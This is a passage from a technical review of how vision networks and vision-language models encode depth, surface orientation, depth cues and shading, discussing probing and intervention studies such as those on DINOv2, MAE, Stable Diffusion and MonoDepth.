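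The biggest improvement came from the architecture. Replacing CLIP's vision transformer with ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, raised its depth score on rooms from 52.5 to 78.1 per cent with the same training data, and varying the training images more raised it to 82.1. But among networks trained on class labels, the transformer beat ConvNeXt by 86.9 to 80.2. CLIP's loss depends on one vector for the whole image, so it may not keep each patch token tied to its own patch. This alone doesn't explain the low score, because a classifier's loss also depends on one output per image, and DeiT III, a classifier, came second in depth. The cause is probably some interaction between the loss and the architecture, but these ready-made networks differ in too many ways at once to isolate it.

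The comparison has no untrained network, so it doesn't show how much of each score comes from training. *From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026) included one in a smaller study of a vision transformer trained on class labels. A linear probe on the eighth of its 12 layers predicted the depth of each patch in NYUv2 with an average error of 0.88 m, compared with 1.12 m for the same layer with random weights. At the last layer, the errors were 0.99 m and 1.09 m. A classifier's activations therefore contain depth information beyond what position in the image provides, but a linear probe recovers only a modest amount of it.

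Results for single images haven't changed much with newer networks. *MuM* (2025) repeated the test of normals on NYUv2 with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, and found that 60.4 per cent of pixels were within 11.25 degrees of the correct normal, about the same as before. In *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025), the depth error was 0.323 for a large video generator, WAN2.1-14B, and 0.534 for DINOv2. But a video model can compare frames, so its advantage may come from camera movement.

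### How the networks store depth

A decoder that combines patches from three stages can recover depth in almost any form, so its success is good evidence that depth information is present but doesn't reliably show that it is explicit. To test the two separately, Zhou and colleagues trained three probes of increasing power on the same frozen activations from layers 6, 12, 18 and 24 of each network.

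The first probe is linear and uses only a patch's own token. The second also works on one patch at a time but has a hidden layer. The third is a decoder like that of El Banani and colleagues, which can combine information from different patches. The scores are the percentage of pixels in NYUv2 whose predicted depth is within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth.

| Network | Linear | One patch, nonlinear | Many patches |
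|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 91.6 | 93.3 | 94.8 |
| iBOT | 82.0 | 83.8 | 85.2 |
| MAE | 60.3 | 63.9 | 70.2 |

The values in the last column are within about a tenth of a percentage point of those El Banani and colleagues found for networks of the same size, so the measurements are reproducible.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that a weighted sum can recover geometry from DINOv2's features, while MAE scatters it across patches. The claim about DINOv2 is convincing, but the evidence for the one about MAE is weaker. The most powerful probe gains 9.9 points over the linear one on MAE, against 3.3 on DINOv2, but DINOv2 had much less room to improve. The stronger probe cut DINOv2's failures by 39 per cent, from 8.4 to 5.2 per cent of pixels, and MAE's by 25 per cent, from 39.7 to 29.8, so in relative terms it helped DINOv2 more.

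MAE's best score is still 21 points below DINOv2's worst. If MAE encoded depth as well as DINOv2 does but spread it across patches, a decoder that combines patches should recover more of it. Either much of the information is missing, or it is in a form that this decoder can't read either. The 6.3 points that MAE gains from combining patches are also ambiguous, because the decoder may be computing some depth itself from edges and textures in neighbouring tokens. It can't be computing most of the depth this way, since a similar decoder reached only 52 per cent on CLIP. Training the decoder on a randomly initialised copy of MAE would show how much it contributes.

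Zhou and colleagues then took the linear probe apart. Its weights form a matrix W with 256 rows, one per depth range, and 4,096 columns, one for each number that it reads from the four layers. *Singular value decomposition* rewrites any such matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ₂₅₆u₂₅₆v₂₅₆ᵀ,

in order of decreasing σ. Each piece measures the activations along one direction v, multiplies the result by σ, and adds a fixed pattern u to the scores of the 256 ranges. The directions are at right angles to each other, so a researcher can keep the first k and drop the rest.

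A good probe could in principle manage with a single direction, despite its 256 outputs. Suppose that the activations along one direction equal the depth t, and that the probe gives the range centred on c the score

tc − c²/2 = t²/2 − (t − c)²/2.

The left side is linear in t, as the probe requires, plus a constant for each range. On the right, t²/2 is the same for every range, so the range whose centre is closest to t gets the highest score. At a depth of 3 m, ranges centred on 2, 3 and 4 m score 4, 4.5 and 4.

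The real probes needed 32 directions for MAE and at least 64 for DINOv2 to keep nearly all their accuracy. Some of the extra directions probably reflect the networks, and some reflect the probe's own training. When Zhou and colleagues trained the DINOv2 probe from three random starting points, the first 16 directions spanned nearly the same space each time, with a similarity above 0.93, but the similarity was low from about 64 directions on.

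MAE needs fewer directions, which seems to contradict the idea that it scatters its geometry. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the coarseness of the depth a linear probe can read from MAE, since coarse depth takes few directions to describe. This is plausible, but it means that a small number of directions can indicate either a well-organized representation or a poor one. Within single layers, MAE needs more directions than DINOv2. Eight directions did almost as well as the full linear probe up to layer 11 of DINOv2, whereas keeping only eight in MAE hurt performance from the first layers.

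Accuracy collapsed after Zhou and colleagues removed the top directions, but this is much weaker evidence because the frozen probe relies most on those directions. Sanghavi's ablation of a single probe direction is circular in the same way.

In *From Recovery to Drop-off*, Hackett, Denis-Remillard and Cassou (2026) trained a new probe after every removal instead of reusing a frozen one. They compared Molmo2-ER, a model that answers questions about images, with a version trained further to control a robot. In the last of 36 layers, a depth probe scored 75.2 per cent on the original and 50.6 per cent on the robot version. They then deleted the output of the feedforward networks, which process each token separately, in the final three layers. A new probe scored 58.4 per cent on the robot version, while the original's score hardly changed. Those layers had therefore been obscuring depth information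 that was still available. A frozen probe could easily have missed this, because its weights were fitted to activations from before the deletion. Each condition had only one training run, so differences of a point or two between conditions mean little.

The layers of DINOv2 also differ in what they make explicit. Linear probes for surface normals did best at layer 18 of 24, for depth at layer 21, and for object categories at the last layer. In the probe that reads four layers together, layers 12 and 18 account for 72 per cent of the squared weights and layer 24 for only 10 per cent. Those shares depend partly on the size of the activations, since a layer with larger activations needs smaller weights to have the same effect. They may not apply to later models, since *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* (2026) builds its depth estimator for DINOv3 around the last layer.

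### Changing depth inside an image generator

DINOv2 and MAE have no depth output, and altering their activations produces nothing a person can look at. An image generator is easier to test because, if it uses an internal depth map, changing the map should change the scene in the finished picture.

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, did this early on with the first version of Stable Diffusion. The model makes a picture from a text prompt by starting with random noise and removing it gradually, over 15 steps in this study. It works on a compressed version of the picture, which a separate network expands into pixels at the end. It was trained on pictures and captions, with no depth data.

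Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures and kept 617 after discarding offensive, corrupted and flat-looking ones. They used MiDaS to estimate a depth map for each. They then trained linear probes on 246 pictures to predict these maps from the model's attention layers, and tested them on the other 371. At the final denoising step, probes on the later layers had an average error of 0.47 in the units of the labels, while no probe on a randomly initialised copy of the model got below 0.95. Most of the improvement came in the first five steps, when the picture still looks like noise. For a picture of a hotel room, the probe recovered the layout at step 5, whereas MiDaS produced no usable depth map from the unfinished picture until step 11.

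They then shifted each depth map by 90 to 120 pixels in both directions, in a picture 512 pixels wide, and adjusted the activations until the probe's prediction matched the shifted map. Using the same prompt and starting noise, they did this in every attention layer for the first three steps, then let the model finish the picture without further changes. They ran MiDaS on the new picture. Over 1,855 attempts, the median difference between the new picture's depth and the shifted map was 0.63, compared with 1.02 without the intervention.

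This result isn't circular, because the adjustment guarantees only that the probe's reading changes, not that the depth of the finished picture does. But shifting a depth map also shifts every object in it, so the layers might depend on where the objects are rather than how far away they are. In a parallel experiment, Chen and colleagues shifted only the outline of the main object, which contains no distances, and the object moved as well. They also compared the intervention with doing nothing, but changes of the same size in unrelated directions would have been a stricter comparison.

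A smaller experiment tested distance more directly. Chen and colleagues inserted a second copy of an object's depth map into a scene and moved the copy progressively farther away. A new object appeared at that place, and in some pictures it shrank or blurred as its assigned distance grew. The shrinking is weak evidence, because they had reduced the copy's outline by hand to keep the perspective right. They had not asked for blur, so the blur suggests that later steps treated the edited quantity as distance. There were only a few such examples, and each took manual work.

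The most careful recent test of this kind concerns camera direction. In *Beyond the Training Cameras*, Peize Ding (2026) rendered pairs of spheres so that their centres stayed at the same two pixels while the camera moved around them. Linear probes on eight frozen models recovered the viewing direction to within a few degrees. CLIP, one of the eight, had an error of 2.7 degrees, so its poor depth scores don't mean that its activations lack geometric information altogether.

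Depth studies could copy Ding's control, a small network that received only measurements of the spheres and their shadows. On new paths near the training cameras, it did as well as the probes, with an error of 2.4 degrees. At camera positions far from those in the training set, its error rose to 63 degrees, while the probes on seven of the eight models stayed between 6 and 9. Only the comparison at distant positions distinguishes a general representation of direction from a few simple image measurements. Depth studies that train and test probes on the same kind of room don't make this comparison. With scanned household objects in place of spheres, most of the probes' advantage disappeared for several models.

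In PixArt-α, an image generator, Ding traced the direction to two dimensions of the spheres' tokens at block 6. Replacing the values in those dimensions with their averages raised the error of direction probes from 7 to 37 degrees in the next block and from 7 to 13 degrees in the last. As a control, removing six other dimensions with slightly more variance had little effect. The later probes were trained before the edit, so some of the rise may be the same artefact as in the frozen-probe experiments, but the control makes it unlikely that the artefact explains all of it.

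Yet when Ding set those two dimensions to a new direction during generation, aiming to rotate the view by 90 or 180 degrees, it turned by 7 degrees at most, although the spheres' material, their shadows and the floor's texture changed. Ding tested only eight pictures. The view probably turned so little because the floor and background determine the picture's perspective, and the edit was applied only to the spheres. Chen and colleagues changed the activations across the whole picture, which may be why their edits worked.

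Shifting a network's activations along a direction found by a probe can sometimes control its output. In *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026), shifting the activations of video generators along the direction for "rolls right" made balls that would have rolled left roll right instead, more often than asking for it in the prompt did. Neither this study nor Ding's study edits depth, so the 2023 experiment is still the most direct evidence that a network trained without depth data uses depth.

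There is no comparable evidence for DINOv2, which gives the best depth readings. Sanghavi came closest for a classifier by copying the depth component of one image's tokens into another's. When this was done in the middle layers, 76 per cent of the resulting change in the depth reading remained at the next layer, but changes made in the early layers fell below 5 per cent within two layers. Sanghavi again measured the effect with a probe, so whether the class label depends on depth remains open.

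### Whether depth and normals describe one surface

A network could have accurate depth and normals without having a 2.5D sketch, if it estimated each separately from different cues. We can use integrability to test for this, because the slopes of a depth map determine the normals.

The closest thing to a test of how depth and surface normals are related in these networks is a set of correlations reported by El Banani and colleagues. Networks that scored high on depth also tended to score high on normals, with correlations above 0.82. Within DINOv2, however, errors on the two tasks were only loosely related, with a correlation of 0.37 across images and 0.13 across individual pixels. El Banani and colleagues attribute this to the different visual cues that the two tasks rely on.

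Even a perfectly consistent surface can produce these low figures, so they don't show that the two disagree. Placing a whole room 20 per cent too far away makes every depth wrong but leaves every normal right. A false ripple on a wall, with an amplitude of 1 cm and a wavelength of 10 cm, is a negligible depth error at 3 m, but its slope reaches 2π × 1/10 = 0.63, which tilts the normal by up to 32 degrees.

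A proper test would convert the decoded depth map into normals and compare them with the decoded normals. *TesserAct* (2025), a model that predicts scenes for robots, gives the necessary relation for a perspective camera and uses it to correct depth maps. If u and v are pixel positions measured from the image centre, f is the focal length in pixels and (n₁, n₂, n₃) is the normal, the depth d satisfies

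∂(log d)/∂u = −n₁ / (n₁u + n₂v + n₃f),

and likewise for v, with n₂ on top. Suppose that the normal probe gives (0.6, 0, −0.8) at the centre of a picture with f = 500. That is a wall turned 37 degrees away from facing the camera, and its depth should grow by 0.6/400, or 0.15 per cent, per pixel. If the decoded depth grows by only 0.05 per cent per pixel, it implies a wall turned by 14 degrees, and the two probes disagree by 23 degrees.

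*GeoNet++* describes a way to compare the depth and surface normals that a network outputs, to see whether they agree. Nobody seems to have published this comparison for depth and normals that probes decode from a frozen network's activations, so we don't know whether those form a single surface. The comparison should focus on the two probes' errors, which would match if both probes decode the same surface.

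Normals don't determine everything in the sketch. *Towards Fast and Scalable Normal Integration using Continuous Components* (2025) gives the example of a chair in front of a wall, where the normals don't determine the distance between the two. A network that represents that distance must therefore get it from something other than orientation.

Two existing results hint that depth and surface normals are at least partly separate. On images of rooms, DeiT III gave the second-best depth of the ten networks probed but worse normals than MAE, whose depth was far worse. If each network held a single surface representation that a probe could read equally well as depth or normals, DeiT III and MAE would rank in the same order on both. However, a depth map can be within 25 per cent of the truth everywhere and still have badly wrong slopes, so the depth score may be an easier test.

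The other hint is that in DINOv2, MAE and iBOT, linear probes decode normals best at an earlier layer than depth. The opposite order would be more natural if the networks first built a depth map and then computed normals from its slopes. This evidence is weak because a probe may work best at a different layer from the one where the network computes the quantity. It would be much more decisive to change the decoded depth in an early layer and check whether the normals change accordingly.

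### Distance in metres

DINOv2's 93 per cent on NYUv2 does not establish that it represents absolute distance, even though the probe had to predict metres. NYUv2 consists of ordinary rooms photographed with one kind of camera, so a probe can learn a fixed conversion from the size of familiar things in the picture to metres, or just learn that a bathroom is smaller than a lecture hall. El Banani and colleagues chose metres for this dataset because it is so regular. When they used metres for objects, the probes learned each object's average distance and none of its shape, so they rescaled the object depths.

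The other studies were not designed to answer this question. Chen and colleagues used labels from MiDaS, which contain only relative depth, and Hackett and colleagues fit the best scale and offset before scoring. Jiang and colleagues measured scale, but only in the outputs of models built to estimate depth in metres. Ten of their 11 models use encoders from the DINOv2 or DINOv3 family. These models usually get the structure of a scene right even when they get its scale wrong, so starting from such an encoder doesn't guarantee correct scale. The encoder may still contain information about scale that later layers fail to use.

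No published study appears to have tested directly whether a frozen network encodes absolute scale. A convincing test would involve training a probe to predict one number per photograph, such as the average distance in metres, from photographs taken in many settings with many cameras. The probe would then be tested on settings absent from training. It would need to beat a baseline that receives only the type of scene, since knowing that a picture shows a kitchen narrows the distance to a few metres.

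Cropping is another simple check. Cutting out the central half of a photograph and enlarging it to full size makes everything in it appear twice as large, as doubling the focal length would, while the true distances stay the same. A probe that has learned a fixed conversion from size to metres will halve its distance estimates, whereas one that reads a real representation of scale should change them much less, provided the crop still contains enough perspective to reveal the longer focal length.

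## Which cues in a single image the networks use for depth

Many different scenes could produce the same photograph, so a network that represents depth in its activations must rely on regularities, which psychologists call *depth cues*, in its training images. Each cue is informative only when some assumption about the world holds, so knowing which cues a network uses helps predict where its depth estimates will be wrong.

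### The cues and what they assume

Most of the cues in this table come from *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?* (van Dijk and de Croon, 2019), which lists cues from research on human vision.

| Cue | What the image shows | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Linear perspective | Lines converge towards a vanishing point | The lines are parallel in the scene, like the edges of a road |
| Height in the image | An object meets the ground closer to the horizon | The ground is flat, the object rests on it, and the camera's height and tilt are known |
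| Familiar size | A known kind of object looks small | Objects of that kind are all about the same size |
| Occlusion | One outline interrupts another | The interrupted shape continues behind the other |
| Texture gradient | Markings become smaller, denser and flatter | The markings are equally large and evenly spread on the surface |
| Cast shadow | A shadow touches an object or lies apart from it | The shadow belongs to that object, and the light comes from above |
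| Blur | Some parts are less sharp than others | The lens causes the blur, and the surfaces themselves have crisp detail |

The list also includes the bluish haze over objects kilometres away, and shading, which reveals more about a surface's shape than its distance. Occlusion shows only which of two surfaces is nearer. Blur indicates how far an object is from the plane of focus, but not whether it is in front of that plane or behind it.

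Familiar size and height in the image can both give a distance in metres:

Z = fH/h,  Z = fY/(y − y₀).

In the first formula, H is the object's true height and h is its height in the image. In the second, Y is the camera's height above the ground, and y − y₀ is how far below the horizon the object touches the ground in the image. With a focal length of 700 pixels and a camera 1.5 m above the road, both formulas put a 1.5 m tall car at 15 m if it is 70 pixels high in the image and its wheels are 70 pixels below the horizon. If someone edits the photograph to shrink the car to 35 pixels, keeping its wheels 70 pixels below the horizon, the first formula (familiar size) gives 30 m and the second (height in the image) still gives 15 m. A network's depth estimate for the edited photograph can therefore show which cue it uses.

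### The depth features of DINOv2

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied DINOv2 without deciding in advance which cues to look for. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of the base-size model, which have 768 numbers per token. The autoencoder's dictionary has 32,000 entries, about eight of which are active for each token, and it accounts for over 88 per cent of the variance in the activations. Sparse autoencoders often learn different entries from one training run to the next, so to make the dictionary more repeatable, they required every entry to be a weighted average of real activations.

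They then ranked the entries by their importance to a linear depth probe. Such a probe computes w·a from a token a. The dictionary approximates the token as z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where each d is an entry and each z says how active it is, so

w·a ≈ z₁(w·d₁) + z₂(w·d₂) + …

Each term is one entry's contribution, and an entry's rank depends on its average contribution over many tokens. This measure is sensible but can overrate entries that are always active. Suppose one entry is active on 1 per cent of tokens, with z = 5 and w·d = 2, and another is active on every token, with z = 1 and w·d = 0.1. Both have an average contribution of 0.1. But the second adds the same amount to every patch, so it can't help distinguish near patches from far ones.

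In the same ranking for *segmentation*, the task of labelling each patch with the kind of thing it shows, the top 50 entries are all active in narrow strips along the outlines of objects, including animal ears, the edges of towers and the spines of sea urchins. These entries point in more similar directions than random entries and span fewer dimensions, so DINOv2 seems to have a compact family of features for object boundaries. The ranking doesn't show whether these features are inactive at a painted stripe, or whether they differ according to which side of the edge the object is on.

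Probes for depth and segmentation often use different entries. Marr's 2.5D sketch represents depth together with the contours where depth changes abruptly, so this separation is slight evidence against a single sketch. But training may have led each probe to use whichever entries most easily predict its own labels.

To find out what the 100 most important depth entries respond to, Fel and colleagues altered photographs in five ways and measured how much each entry's activity changed. They used a median filter to suppress shadows, a global blur to remove fine detail, a high-pass filter to bring out geometric patterns, edge enhancement to retain contours, and a warp to distort perspective. This gave every entry a sensitivity profile. They plotted the profiles with UMAP, a method that places similar items near each other on a flat map, and found three clusters:

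- *Projective geometry* features were sensitive to the warp and the high-pass filter. The pictures that activated them contained converging lines.
- *Shadow* features were sensitive mainly to the median filter. Their pictures contained cast shadows and soft changes in lighting.
- *Frequency transition* features were sensitive to the blur and the median filter. They responded to abrupt changes between fine and coarse detail, much like InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors.

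### How well the three families hold up

A single alteration can affect more than one cue. A median filter replaces every pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, which erases both fine texture and small shadows, though a shadow much wider than the neighbourhood would mostly survive. Two of the three clusters are sensitive to this filter, so the name "shadow" depends heavily on someone's judgement of the example pictures.

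Those judgements can be wrong, because a feature may be active in one part of an image but depend on another. Fel and colleagues found this in features important for classification. For rabbits, foxes, cats and many other classes, one of the top features is active everywhere except on the animal, but only if the animal is in the picture. When they masked random parts of the image, covering the animal had the largest effect. A depth feature that is active on a shaded floor might likewise depend on the wall next to it.

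The clusters also aren't sharply separated. Fel and colleagues described some depth features as mixed in the paper's main text and many as mixed in its appendix. A month later, in a summary for their institute's website, they wrote that most are mixed and a subset is strongly selective. The three families may be the extremes of a continuum.

The experiment couldn't have found a family for height in the image, familiar size or occlusion, because none of the five alterations moves an object up or down, changes its size relative to its surroundings, or places something in front of it. DINOv2 could still use height, since three dictionary entries are active in every image and mark whether a patch is on the left, on the right or at the bottom.

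The ranking also depends on an external probe, so DINOv2 may not use these features for depth. A more demanding test would remove one family of features, train a new depth probe on the rest, and check where the errors grow. If the projective features encode perspective, removing them should increase errors more in long corridors than in close-ups of a cluttered desk.

### Six cues in twenty networks

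Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024), in *DepthCues*, started from a list of cues instead. They froze 20 networks and trained small nonlinear probes on each for six tasks:

- Height in the image: locate the horizon, in photographs rotated by up to 30 degrees.
- Perspective: locate the main vanishing point.
- Occlusion: decide whether something partly hides a given object.
- Shadow: decide whether a given shadow belongs to a given object.
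- Size: decide which of two objects is larger in the real world.
- Texture gradient: decide which of two regions on a textured plane is nearer.

Depth Anything V2, trained to estimate depth, had the best average. DINOv2 and Stable Diffusion were in the top five, and CLIP came last, as it did when El Banani and colleagues probed networks for depth. MiDaS, another depth network, ranked below several networks trained without depth labels. No network did well on all six tasks.

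Networks that scored higher on the cues also tended to score higher on a linear depth probe. The rank correlations were moderate to high for every task, while the correlations with ImageNet classification accuracy were low, so the link is probably not explained by some networks being better at everything. The correlations don't show that networks derive depth from the cues, because a network could also use depth to solve the cue tasks. For example, an object's true height is H = hZ/f, where h is its height in the image, Z is its depth and f is the focal length, so a network that gets depth from another source can use it to work out which of two objects is larger.

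Danier and colleagues also trained DINOv2 further on the six tasks and then fitted a linear depth probe to NYUv2. Accuracy fell slightly, from 87.8 to 87.1 per cent. It rose to 88.5 per cent when the probe used both the original and the retrained features, while pairing the original features with random noise gave no gain. The improvement is small, and it may come from combining two versions of the network, regardless of what the second has learned. Retraining the second copy on an unrelated task would be a fairer control than noise.

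DINOv2 was weakest on texture gradient. Three of the top four networks on that task, including DUSt3R, had learned from several views of the same scene. Danier and colleagues suggest that seeing a surface from different positions teaches a network to attend to the surface's fine detail. Texture gradient was also the only task with computer-rendered images, which may have put some networks at a disadvantage.

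Some networks trained on single images do represent slant from texture, so the weakness can't be a general insensitivity to texture in such networks. *Anchored, Not Graded* (Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues, 2026) examined four vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words. The pictures showed folded surfaces covered in dots, with no shading or outline to reveal their slant. After the first layer of each model's image encoder, a linear probe explained about 99 per cent of the variation in slant relative to the line of sight. One of the encoders was a version of CLIP.

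A difference between the two tasks may explain the results. All of Zhang and colleagues' surfaces had similar dots, so a probe could learn a fixed rule for converting the dots' size and flattening into slant. The planes in *DepthCues* had many different textures, so no such rule would work, and the probe had to compare the density of one texture in two places. DINOv2 may represent how fine a texture is without representing how that fineness changes across a surface. If so, the paper's name for the third family of depth features, "frequency transitions", is more accurate than the later summary's name, "texture gradient".

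### Networks trained to estimate depth

A network that outputs a depth map is easier to test, because a researcher can edit the picture and see how the map changes. In *Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Hu, Zhang and Okatani (2019) studied how much of the picture such a network needs by training a second network to choose which pixels to keep. The loss penalised the number of pixels kept and any change in the estimated depth map.

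On indoor photographs, keeping 92 per cent of the pixels hardly affected the accuracy. Keeping 36 per cent raised the root-mean-square error by 37 per cent, from 0.555 to 0.758, and keeping 22 per cent raised it to 0.882. The network could thus estimate depth from a minority of the pixels, but much less accurately. The pattern of kept pixels may also have helped, since the second network received the whole picture and could encode information about the layout in the shape of the mask.

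The masks dropped a strong edge at the bottom of a cabinet but kept a weaker one where the cabinet met the wall. In road scenes, they kept a guard rail, dropped a white line painted on the road, and almost always kept the area around the vanishing point. Keeping that area is consistent with the networks using perspective, but distant points also produce the largest errors in metres, so the loss alone could explain it. The masks often filled in small objects completely, and Hu and colleagues conjectured that the networks recognised these objects and used their sizes.

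Van Dijk and de Croon tested that conjecture on four convolutional networks trained on KITTI, a set of road scenes filmed from a car. They cut cars out of some pictures and pasted them into others, at relative distances from 1 to 3. In one set, the car's size and position both changed with distance, as they would in reality. In another, only the position changed, and in a third, only the size.

With both cues, three of the networks gave estimates that followed the true distance closely, and the fourth overestimated it. With position alone, all four still estimated the distance roughly correctly. With size alone, their estimates did not change. These networks had learned the second formula above, not the first. This is a good strategy on KITTI because the road is nearly flat, the camera height is fixed, and the formula works for objects of any size.

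The strategy requires knowing where the horizon is. In MonoDepth, the network that van Dijk and de Croon studied most closely, the horizon implied by the depth map moved by only 0.6 pixels for every pixel the true horizon moved. Suppose a bump in the road tips the camera so that the picture shifts down by 10 pixels. A network that allows for only 6 of them will place the wheels of the car in the earlier example 74 pixels below the horizon instead of 70, and estimate its distance as 14.2 m instead of 15 m, an error of 5 per cent. For a car at 52.5 m, whose wheels are 20 pixels below the horizon, the estimate drops to about 44 m, an error of 17 per cent.

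Shadows also affected whether MonoDepth detected an object. A refrigerator and a dog pasted onto the road did not appear in its depth map until van Dijk and de Croon painted a dark shadow under them. A black bar at least 13 pixels thick was enough to make the network detect an object and place it within 10 per cent of the distance it gave for a realistic shape. A white bar with similar contrast didn't work. Nearly every car in KITTI has a dark strip beneath it, and the network apparently used that strip to find where an object touches the ground.

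These findings are specific to particular networks and training sets. *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?* repeated the experiments with DPT, a transformer trained on much more varied data before KITTI. DPT still relied on where an object touches the ground, but less so, and size contributed to its accuracy. It also followed changes in the camera's tilt better and detected the refrigerator without a shadow. Both the architecture and the training data changed, so either could be responsible.

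Another approach is to build a network that processes different kinds of information separately. Ul Abidin, Dimas and Iakovidis (2026), in *Self-Supervised Perceptually Interpretable Monocular Depth Estimation*, split each picture into red-green contrast, blue-yellow contrast, coarse lightness and fine texture, and gave each to a separate branch. The full model had an average relative error of 0.121 on KITTI. When branches were trained on their own, the error was 0.126 for fine texture, 0.134 for red-green contrast and 0.139 for the worst branch. The errors are probably this close because converging lines and the positions of wheels survive in every channel, so separating colour from texture doesn't separate the depth cues.

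### Pictures in which the cues disagree

Much larger models also rely more on height than on size. Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, rendered pairs of simple objects in a room and asked 11 vision-language models which was closer. They could set distance, apparent size and height in the image independently, because the objects didn't have to rest on the floor. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 94.4 per cent of the time when both cues agreed with the true distance, 50.2 per cent when the nearer object looked smaller, and 42.8 per cent when the nearer object was higher in the image.

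Conflicting height cues did more damage than conflicting size cues in eight of the 11 models. Ordinary photographs would encourage this greater reliance on height. In the indoor photographs that Zou and Marttinen used, the lower object was nearer in 76.3 per cent of pairs that differed clearly in height in the image, while the larger object was nearer in only 58.1 per cent of pairs that differed clearly in apparent size.

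The models' activations contained more accurate depth information than their answers did. For the rendered pairs with conflicting height, a linear probe on Qwen's object tokens gave the right depth order 99 per cent of the time. The renderings included fog and a light at the camera, so the probe may have relied on how hazy or dim an object looked. On real photographs with the same conflict, the gap was much smaller, with the probe right 82.6 per cent of the time and the model 75 per cent.

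Zou and Marttinen then added the probe's direction to the tokens of whichever object the probe placed nearer, and subtracted it from the other object's tokens. Qwen's accuracy rose from 42.8 to 71.4 per cent on images with a conflicting height cue and from 50.2 to 90.8 per cent on images with a conflicting size cue, while random directions had almost no effect. The change in Qwen's answers shows that later layers can respond to this direction. It is less certain that they normally do, because the added vector was as long as an average token's vector. On photographs the gains were only a few percentage points, and two Gemma models got worse.

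*CueClash* (Dan, 2026) extended the idea from distance to other relations, such as whether an object would fit through a gap. In one rendered scene, a cube is 1.12 units wide and the gap behind it is 1.85 units wide, so the cube would fit, but in the picture the cube covers 132 pixels and the gap only 60. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, all at low reasoning effort, answered that it wouldn't fit. Across all relations, their accuracy was 18 to 37 percentage points higher when measurements in the picture pointed to the right answer than when they pointed to the wrong one. The difference was 7 to 29 points when two relations with confounded examples were left out. The same models were right at least 99 per cent of the time when given the objects' coordinates on the ground and a definition of each relation, so they lose the information somewhere between the picture and the layout.

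Tests of current models that output depth maps mostly use illusions. *Stereo Anywhere* (2024) describes 26 real scenes with flat printed patterns that look like holes in a wall or floor, and single-image methods readily predict holes there. *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (2025) found similar failures with pictures of scenes and with screens that replay them. These results confirm that the models rely on pictorial cues, but a good illusion fakes several cues at once, so it can't show which one a model used. A painted hole and a real one also produce the same image when seen from the right position.

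The frame of a poster or the wall around it can show that the picture is flat. *The 3D Mirage* (2025) therefore pairs each illusion with a version that has different surroundings. Depth models predict relief on nearly flat surfaces, and this relief changes with the surroundings even though the surface is the same.

Errors on ordinary photographs are weaker evidence of which cues a network uses. *Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Human-Likeness* (2025) compares models' depth estimates with people's at 16 points in each picture, after removing the agreement that comes from both being right. Some models partly reproduce people's mistakes, even after a correction for overall scale and offset. These shared mistakes could come from shared cues, but a model and a person can also misjudge the same wall for different reasons. A more direct comparison would be to paste a shrunken car into the photographs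 and compare the models' estimates of its distance with people's.

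## Surface colour, shading and light

A vision system can infer a surface's shape from shading only if it can distinguish shading from surface colour. A grey patch on a vase could be dark glaze in full light, or pale glaze where the vase curves away from the lamp. We might therefore expect separate representations of material and light in a network that infers shape from shading.

### One measurement, two unknowns

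In 1978 the computer scientists Harry Barrow and Jay Martin Tenenbaum proposed that vision should turn a picture into a set of *intrinsic images*. Each is a map of one property of the visible surfaces, aligned with the picture. Their examples were range, orientation, reflectance and incident illumination (quoted in Bhattad, McKee and Hoiem, 2023, *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More*). Range and orientation also appear in Marr's 2.5D sketch. Reflectance and illumination are needed to explain the brightness of a surface with a given orientation.

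According to Barron and Malik, the term gradually narrowed to mean the separation of albedo from *shading*, which is the brightness a surface would have if it were painted white. For a matte surface,

I = A × S,

where I is the brightness of a pixel, A the albedo and S the shading. Each pixel gives one equation with two unknowns. Any shading map that is at least as bright as the picture everywhere will do, because A = I/S is then a possible albedo map.

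The classic solution is to assume that paint changes abruptly and shading changes gradually. Edwin Land used this assumption in his Retinex theory of 1971, and Berthold Horn turned it into a practical algorithm. Taking logarithms gives log I = log A + log S, so each step in log brightness between neighbouring pixels is the sum of a paint step and a shading step. For example, a row of pixels with brightness 100, 98, 96, 48, 47, 46 has log steps of about −0.02, −0.02, −0.69, −0.02 and −0.02. The algorithm attributes the large step to paint and the small ones to shading. It then adds up each set of steps separately, which gives an albedo that halves in the middle of the row and shading values of 100, 98, 96, 96, 94 and 92.

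This fails at the corner of a room or the edge of a sharp shadow, where shading changes abruptly, and wherever paint fades gradually. Barron and Malik use a softer version, favouring paint that changes rarely but sharply. Their penalty grows ever more slowly as the change in albedo gets bigger. If it were the square root of each step in log albedo, the penalty would be 0.8 for a single step of 0.64 and 3.2 for the same change spread over 16 steps of 0.04.

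Many earlier algorithms treated shading simply as an image. Barron and Malik's program instead computes it from a depth map and a light, which rules out many solutions. At the corner of a room, for example, the shading on the two walls must be consistent with each wall's angle to the light.

A network that separates surface colour from lighting should have some activations that track albedo and stay the same when the lighting changes, and others that track the lighting and stay the same when a surface is repainted. Decoding both albedo and shading is weaker evidence of this separation than it may seem, because log brightness is the sum of log albedo and log shading. If one linear probe decodes log brightness with weights w₁ and another decodes log albedo with weights w₂, then w₁ − w₂ decodes log shading. A more demanding test would use pairs of patches with the same brightness in the image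 but different albedo, such as white paper in shadow and grey paper in sunlight, and check whether the albedo probe distinguishes them.

### Solid-shape units in monkeys and AlexNet

Some units in classifiers respond to shading in a way that suggests they encode solid shape. In *Early Emergence of Solid Shape Coding in Natural and Deep Network Vision*, Srinath, Emonds and colleagues (2021) compared these units with neurons in monkey area V4, which researchers had long studied with flat patterns.

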